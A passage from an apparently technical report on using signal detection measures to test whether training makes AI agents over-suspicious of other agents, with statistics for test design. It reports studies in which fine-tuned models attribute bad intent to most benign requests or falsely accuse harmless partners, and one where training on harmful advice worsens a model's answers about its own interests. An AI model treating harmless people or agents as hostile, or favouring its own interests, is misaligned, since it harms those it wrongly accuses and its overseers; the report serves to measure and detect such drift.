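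Post-training improved some judgments. Laubrock also asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could distinguish true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but the Apertus base model had a d' of −0.88 and the OLMo 2 base model only 0.80. After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus reached 4.54, the maximum the test could measure, and OLMo 2 reached 3.36. The base models may have ignored the "not" and judged whether the city and country belonged together.

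The training data may explain the opposite results. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, and a keyword search found none asking whether a text came from an AI. But the search may have missed some, and other data might have taught the models to handle negation.

Laubrock tested the effect of training data by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news text. The labels on these judgments were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. The table gives the d' values, averaged over three training runs.

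| Texts judged | No added judgments | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels made the model excellent at judging news and better at judging textbook summaries, but worse than chance at judging chats. It had learned the signs of AI-written news, some of which indicated the opposite in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also did worse than chance on chats, and its scores correlated at .68 with the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats. A probe trained on chats could still separate them after fine-tuning, with a d' of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before.

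An agent that learns to recognise hostility from correctly labelled examples of one kind could fail in the same way. In code review, an unexplained change might be a good sign of sabotage, while in bargaining an honest agent may have every reason not to explain its offers. Developers should therefore test a trained agent on kinds of interaction that the training left out. (The experiment didn't reproduce the decline after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so it shows that labels can misdirect a model's answers, not that they caused that decline.)

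### Overreacting to a stated base rate

Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. Laubrock told them either that 20% of the texts came from AI or that 80% did. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln(16), or 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by only 6–51% of that amount. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount, and the shift varied between texts.

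Some of this reflects more extreme log-odds in general, since the post-trained models also made larger distinctions between individual texts. The wording also mattered, as naming the human share first instead of the AI share cut Gemma 3 4B's shift from 10.65 to 5.61.

An agent that overreacts like this might become too trusting when its developer tells it that hostility is rare. Suppose it gives a stated base rate twice the proper weight. If the developer says that 10% of senders are hostile (odds of 1 to 9), the agent would behave as if the odds were 1 to 81, or about 1%. A developer who supplies a base rate to correct an agent's suspicion should check how far the criterion moves.

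### Preference training that inflates danger

Training may also make a model's probabilities too high while leaving its ranking of cases largely intact. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied a small language model that predicted what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. Nine of the 12 possible outcomes were hazards, in which the cube fell or something hit a protected object. Initially, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only about 2 percentage points on average.

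They then trained it on comparisons. A judge who knew how a push had ended said which of two candidate outcomes was closer to the real one. The Bradley–Terry loss, widely used for learning from preferences, raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's:

loss = −ln[p(winner) ÷ (p(winner) + p(loser))]

The judge was always truthful, but an outcome can win comparisons without being likely. Suppose a push ends safely 90% of the time, in a crash 10% of the time and never in a scrape, and the judge places a scrape between the other two. The scrape beats the crash whenever the push ends safely, and it beats the safe outcome whenever the push ends in a crash. If the judge compares each pair equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives 81% to the safe outcome, 16% to the scrape and 3% to the crash. The model then puts the probability of a hazard at 19% instead of 10%, although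 every comparison was correct. More comparisons would not help, because these probabilities already minimise the loss.

In the experiment, the trained model assigned 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occurred in the situation it was judging. It rejected a push if the hazard probability was above 0.23, a threshold Shi and colleagues had chosen for the original model. Wrongly rejected pushes rose from 1.7% of all cases to about 13%, while wrongly allowed ones fell from 3.7% to zero. The threshold was still 0.23, although the decisions alone would suggest that the model had lowered its criterion. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the loss in performance.

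Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which took the judge's rule into account, kept wrong rejections below 2%. The Bradley–Terry loss may not explain all of the increase, since further training on the model's own predictions raised wrong rejections to 5.9%. The harm also depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. Four outcomes were physically impossible, and all four counted as hazards. When Shi and colleagues removed them, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but the average error in the hazard probability was less than 1 point higher than with the other loss.

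Preference training would therefore inflate an agent's estimates of hostility only if it wrongly shifted probability toward hostile explanations. Re-tuning the threshold would correct the decisions, but developers need cases where they know the truth to do this, and preference comparisons often appeal to them because such cases are scarce.

### Training on suspicion itself

Two studies trained models to expect bad intent, but their results can't separate sensitivity from criterion. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B, each on about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads. One copy's training documents described people as mostly using AI assistants to exploit others. That copy attributed negative intent to 78% of benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

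The false alarm rate rose from .02 to .78. Since z(.78) − z(.02) is 2.8, the criterion moved by at least 2.8 standard deviations relative to the harmless cases. Whether the model also became worse at telling malicious requests from benign ones depends on its hit rate.

The suspicion was mainly about people. In a game where the model could send up to $10 to a partner who might return some of it, the suspicious copy sent an average of $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The suspicious copy may have learned a high base rate of exploitation from the documents, which would lower its criterion even if it read each request correctly.

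In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models on 1,000 everyday events, such as a neighbour looking at the house, and rewarded suspicious responses. The trained models then gave more probability to negative and threatening interpretations in open-ended language tasks that went beyond the situations in their training. Hits and false alarms can't be calculated for these tasks because they have no true answers.

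### Telling the changes apart

Suppose an agent gives each message a score x for hostility and answers "hostile" when x is above a threshold L. Training could change its answers in several ways:

- **A moved criterion.** L falls and the scores stay the same. Hits and false alarms both rise, and the AUC doesn't change.
- **An inflated scale.** The score becomes g(x), where g is an increasing function that gives higher values than before. The agent now answers "hostile" at lower values of x, just as if L had fallen. The AUC is unchanged because the messages keep their order. Raising the threshold to g(L) restores every original answer, since g(x) > g(L) exactly when x > L.
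- **Lost discrimination.** The agent no longer represents the difference between hostile and harmless messages as clearly. Its scores overlap more, the AUC falls, and no threshold can restore the original performance.
- **A broken readout.** The agent still represents the difference, but its score gives the wrong weight to some cues. The AUC falls, and if a valid cue counts in the wrong direction, it can fall below 0.5. A probe still separates the messages.

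The table applies these changes to the reference agent, which starts with a hit rate of .80, a false-alarm rate of .20 and an AUC of .88. Half the messages are hostile. Training raises the false-alarm rate to .40 in every row.

| | Hit rate | AUC | Stated probability for a message at the old midpoint | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved criterion | .92 | .88 | 50% | Unchanged |
| Inflated scale | .92 | .88 | 73% | Unchanged |
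| Lost discrimination | .70 | .71 | Less reliable | Worse |
| Broken readout | .70 | .71 | Less reliable | Unchanged |

Verdicts alone can separate the first two rows from the last two, but the other distinctions require probabilities and probes. An agent's stated probability would also rise if it assumed a higher base rate of hostility. Telling the agent the true base rate reveals this only if the agent doesn't overreact to it.

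The natural way to restore lost discrimination is to retrain on better examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained classifiers on two models' activations to detect whether a passage answered a question. The classifiers did worse on real passages when their training examples of unanswerable questions had no passage at all, with AUCs of 0.923 and 0.904 instead of 0.947 and 0.934. They still did worse when all the classifiers were calibrated the same way, and no change of threshold could close the gap. For the same reason, a classifier for hostility would probably need training examples that look suspicious but are harmless.

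Examples in the prompt may improve a broken readout. Sixteen labelled texts reliably raised d' on the chats in 8 of the 11 model conditions that Laubrock tested. But the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five direct comparisons.

Probe results can also mislead. A probe that already scores at the test's maximum can't reveal a moderate loss of information, and one trained on a single kind of message may fail on another, as the news probe did on chats. Retraining a probe after each stage shows whether the information is still there, while reusing the original probe, as Cao and colleagues did, shows whether the model still represents it in the same way. If the original probe fails and a new one succeeds, training has changed how the model represents the information but hasn't removed it.

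## A worked test of one agent before and after training

Suppose a company trains its purchasing agent to negotiate better prices, and staff then notice that it accuses other companies' agents of bad faith more often. The company still has the checkpoint from before the training, so it can test both versions. In the illustrative test below, the hit and false-alarm rates are invented, and the other figures for this agent are calculated from them.

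### Building and running the test

The cases can come from the noisy game with scripted partners. In one setting, a partner has promised to deliver parts in each of five rounds, and in another, it has promised to keep a shared file up to date. As before, a harmless partner fails by accident in 10% of rounds and a hostile one fails in 60%. The prompt gives both rates and the proportion of partners that are hostile, which is half. It describes each failure without implying that the partner chose it.

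A scenario family consists of all the cases built on one setting. The test uses 440 families, each with one hostile and one harmless record, and each record comes in two paraphrases.

The cases should exclude the incidents that alarmed the staff. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how fine-tuning changed the behaviour of two small open models. In a preliminary run, training on harmful medical advice made one model's answers about its own interests worse by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan had picked out that result because it was large, so he tested it again with new questions, and the change shrank to 12 points.

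The company then runs both checkpoints on the same cases, extending the payoff test from earlier to both answer wordings and both reasoning settings:

1. Ask for the probability of hostility, without costs.
2. In fresh conversations, ask for verdicts at equal costs (the main comparison), then at 3:1 and 1:3.
3. Ask for each verdict under both the "hostile" and the "harmless" wording, and average the two values of d' and of c.
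4. Repeat everything once with nothing changed.
5. Do all of this with step-by-step reasoning on and again with it off.

The repeat in step 4 is what Kaplan calls a null test. The true difference between two runs of one checkpoint is zero, so a 95% interval for it should exclude zero about one time in twenty. In his data on self-interest, the interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, which suggests his error bars were about the right size. Both checkpoints should also run side by side on one server, because he found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

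Step 5 matters because reasoning can hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two models gave acceptable answers about self-interest almost equally often. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice did so 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan measured only the share of acceptable answers, so the gap could reflect a change in criterion, sensitivity or both. Either way, an agent that passes a test of suspicion with reasoning on could still fail once someone turns reasoning off to save money.

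The company could also usefully borrow the comparison with a copy trained on correct advice. It would give a second copy of its old checkpoint the same amount of training on ordinary negotiations, without the bluffing and broken promises. Comparing the two trained copies would help it tell whether that content caused a shift or whether any further training would have caused one.

### Two outcomes with the same false-alarm rate

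The table shows the results for two possible outcomes of training, at equal costs. Before training, the agent matches the reference agent from earlier. After training, it accuses 39% of harmless partners in both outcomes. The 95% intervals assume 440 independent cases of each kind per checkpoint.

| | Before | After: outcome one | After: outcome two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | .80 | .92 | .80 |
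| False-alarm rate, FA | .20 | .39 | .39 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.56 | −0.28 |
| Change in d' | | 0.00 (−0.28 to +0.28) | −0.56 (−0.82 to −0.30) |
| Change in c | | −0.56 (−0.70 to −0.42) | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) |

Outcome one is a pure criterion shift. The agent flags more partners as hostile, both correctly and incorrectly, but tells hostile partners from harmless ones as well as before. Raising its criterion until the false-alarm rate returned to .20 would also return the hit rate to .80. In outcome two, the same correction would leave a hit rate of only .61.

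Both measures change in outcome two, but a single misleading cue would produce exactly these changes if it made only harmless partners look more hostile, by 0.56 standard deviations. The company should look for a cue that harmless partners often show, such as a hard opening offer, before concluding that training did two kinds of damage.

c can fall even when an agent's judgments improve. If the hit rate had risen to .92 while the false-alarm rate stayed at .20, d' would be 2.25 and c would again be −0.28, but the agent would judge harmless partners hostile no more often than before. The same problem arises in studies of human learning. *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise* describes measuring people's criterion each day at the contrast they detected 79% of the time on the first day. Hit rates at that contrast typically rise with practice, which lowers c unless false alarms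 also fall. Reports of a shift in c should therefore include the hit and false-alarm rates.

The company can't tell from the verdicts whether outcome one came from a lower threshold or from inflated estimates of danger. To find out, it needs to interpret the probabilities from step 1 as described in the previous section.

### How many cases

Each rate comes from a limited number of cases, so z(H) and z(FA) are uncertain. Jeff Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, gives the standard approximation, which dates from 1967:

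variance of z(p) ≈ p(1 − p)/(n × φ(z)²)

Here n is the number of cases used to calculate the rate, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z(p). The curve is low in its tails, so rates near 0 or 1 give imprecise values of z.

Suppose an agent has a hit rate of .90 and a false-alarm rate of .40, each from 200 cases. The variance is 0.0146 for z(H) and 0.0080 for z(FA). If the hostile and harmless cases are independent, the variance of d' is the sum of these, 0.0226, and its standard error is the square root, 0.15. The standard error of c is half as large, about 0.075, because c is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(FA), and that sum has the same variance as d'.

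Small tests give much less precise estimates. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives a d' of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50 for a test with 14 cases of each kind, a hit rate of 10/14 and a false-alarm rate of 4/14. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from barely above chance to more than 2.

To plan a comparison, the company has to decide how small a shift it wants to detect. A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). At rates of .90 and .40, the standard error of the difference in c between two checkpoints is about 1.5/√n, where n is the number of independent cases of each kind per checkpoint. For a shift of 0.2 to equal 2.8 standard errors, n must be about 440. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take four times as many cases.

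The approximation is adequate at this size. Jeff Miller found that confidence intervals based on it are quite accurate from about 50–100 trials per condition. But Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated tests with 20 to 80 trials of each kind and found that the approximation could greatly overestimate the variance. They recommend Miller's exact calculation instead.

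Both checkpoints should also answer the same number of cases, because estimates of d' have a bias that depends on the number of cases. Jeff Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had the same true sensitivity, but one group did 20 trials of each kind and the other did 80. The group with fewer trials came out significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, instead of the expected 2.5%. If one checkpoint gives no usable answer to a case, the company should drop that case for both.

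### Paraphrases are not new cases

Suppose the company had written only 110 families, with four versions of each record. It would still have 440 hostile and 440 harmless prompts, but an agent that judges one version of a late delivery hostile will probably judge the other three the same way. If answers within a family correlated at .6, each set of 440 answers would carry about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the true standard errors would be 1.7 times the calculated ones.

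This effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage tripled once he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

Using the same cases for both checkpoints makes the comparison more precise, because some settings look sinister to both versions of the agent, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the company compares answers case by case. If the two checkpoints' answers correlate at .5, the variance of the difference halves, and about 220 families would be enough. (Evan Miller's example gives a reduction of a third for that correlation, but his formula gives a half.) The correlation is unknown until the test has run, so it is safer to plan for 440.

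A bootstrap accounts for both the grouping and the pairing. The company draws 440 families at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers from both checkpoints for each family it draws. It recalculates the changes in d' and c, repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap also accounts for the correlation between hits and false alarms, which the formula misses. Each family supplies a hostile and a harmless case, so a sinister setting raises hits and false alarms together. This makes c less precise than the formula implies and d' more precise.

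An alternative is to fit a regression with a term for each family. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to set one up to estimate d' and c with their uncertainty. The regression can also be used when the false-alarm rate is exactly zero.

Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces noise, up to a point. In one of Evan Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The repeat run in step 4 already provides the second answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In a similar example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions.

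### Showing that sensitivity stayed the same

To call outcome one a pure criterion shift, the company has to show that d' did not change. A non-significant difference doesn't show this. With only 50 cases of each kind, the change in d' would have a p-value of about .15 even in outcome two, where the agent lost a third of its sensitivity.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The company first chooses the largest change in d' that it would be willing to ignore. Suppose it chooses 0.3, which would raise the false-alarm rate at a neutral criterion from 20% to about 24%. It then calculates a 90% interval for the change and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each side separately at the 5% level.)

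In outcome one, the interval runs from −0.23 to +0.24, so the agent passes, but partly by luck. Even if d' had stayed the same, chance differences would have pushed one end of the interval past 0.3 in either direction in about two tests out of three. For an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 860 cases of each kind per checkpoint, nearly twice as many as are needed to detect a shift of 0.2 in c. With a margin of 0.2 instead of 0.3, it needs about 1,900.

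Servajean and Servajean used a margin of ±0.1 for both d' and c, and called a difference negligible only if its 95% interval lay entirely within that margin. At this agent's rates, that margin would require more than 7,000 cases of each kind. They had at least 10,000 trials per condition, which few developers will have for realistic interactions between agents. If the company doesn't have enough cases for a narrow margin, it can report the smallest one its data would support, as Kaplan does. For outcome one, this is ±0.24.

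If the two curves have unequal widths, the test can err in either direction. For example, if the hostile curve is wider, with a slope s of 0.8, a shift of −0.56 in c would by itself lower d' by about 0.13. The equivalence test should therefore use either d_a, which the company can calculate from the verdicts at the three cost ratios, or the AUC of the stated probabilities.

### Suspicion or general caution

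Training might have made the agent quicker to report any problem, including a faulty machine. To test this, the company can rewrite every record as the machine version of the game, in which the agent must say whether a machine is broken, and keep the numbers, base rate and costs the same.

The company subtracts the change in c on the control from the change in c on the hostility cases. The table shows two possible results for outcome one, with 440 cases of each kind in both tasks.

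| | General caution | Specific suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in c, hostile partners | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Change in c, broken machines | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Difference | −0.16 | −0.56 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.36 to +0.03 | −0.76 to −0.37 |

In the first column, most of the shift also appears with machines, and we can't tell from the data whether any of it is specific to hostility. A line in the prompt about trusting other agents would probably leave most of the problem in place. In the second column, the shift appears only in judgments about other agents. The difference between the shifts in the two tasks combines four estimates of c, whereas a single shift combines two, so detecting a hostility-specific shift of 0.2 requires about 880 cases of each kind in each task.

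The control must be as difficult as the hostility test, which the company can check by comparing d' on the two tasks before training. If the agent now gives misses 2.6 times as much weight, relative to false alarms, as it did before, its best criterion falls by 0.56 at a d' of 1.68 but by only 0.32 on an easier control with a d' of 3. The company would then wrongly take the 0.24 difference for suspicion of other agents.

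But a broken machine is still a bad outcome, so this control can't separate caution from a general readiness to say that something is present. In a second control, the agent could judge which of two equally good suppliers sent a shipment, when one uses blue boxes 10% of the time and the other 60%. If the criterion shifts on this task too, the training has affected more than the agent's judgments of danger.

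Kaplan's results are a reason to analyse the tasks separately. In his preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour clearly changed, but the average over all seven did not.

### When no earlier checkpoint exists

Many developers rent a model from a provider and never have access to the version before its latest training. They can still measure d' and c for the current model, but they need a different baseline.

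The easiest comparison for an agent in this game is an ideal observer, because the script's probabilities are known. If both kinds of error are equally bad and half the partners are hostile, the best rule is to accuse after two or more failures. This rule catches 91% of hostile partners and accuses 8% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of about 2.75 and a c of almost zero. The agent in outcome one catches 92% of hostile partners but accuses 39% of harmless ones. It is too ready to accuse at these stakes and uses the evidence less well than it could, but it might have had the same faults before the training.

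Testing human judges shows how the agent compares with the people it works for, but any one judge gives only a rough estimate. In *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, each doctor decided whether to make an urgent referral in 24 cases that called for one and 24 that did not. With that many cases, a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20, the standard error of one judge's c is about 0.2, so the company would have to average over many people.

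Sibling models, such as another release of the same size from the same developer, seem to be the closest substitute for a missing checkpoint, but they differ in their data and in every later stage of training, so a gap between them can't show which part was responsible. Siblings also aren't consistently similar enough for an outlier to suggest that something in its training moved it. On FLIPACT, Dong and colleagues found crossing points between +1.57 and +1.77 in three generations of Gemma models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, but Qwen3-32B was at +0.14 and Qwen3.5-27B at +2.68, and the two Mistral-Small-24B releases were even further apart.

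All three comparisons can reveal an offset, but none can show that a particular round of training caused it. If the training data are available, the developer can train an open model on them and test it before and after. A shift toward suspicion would show that the data can make a model more suspicious. That would make it more plausible that the training caused the original agent's offset, but would not prove it.

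Kaplan notes that providers update models under unchanged names. Developers who rent a model can at least prepare for the next update by running the test now and keeping the cases, settings and full answers for comparison.
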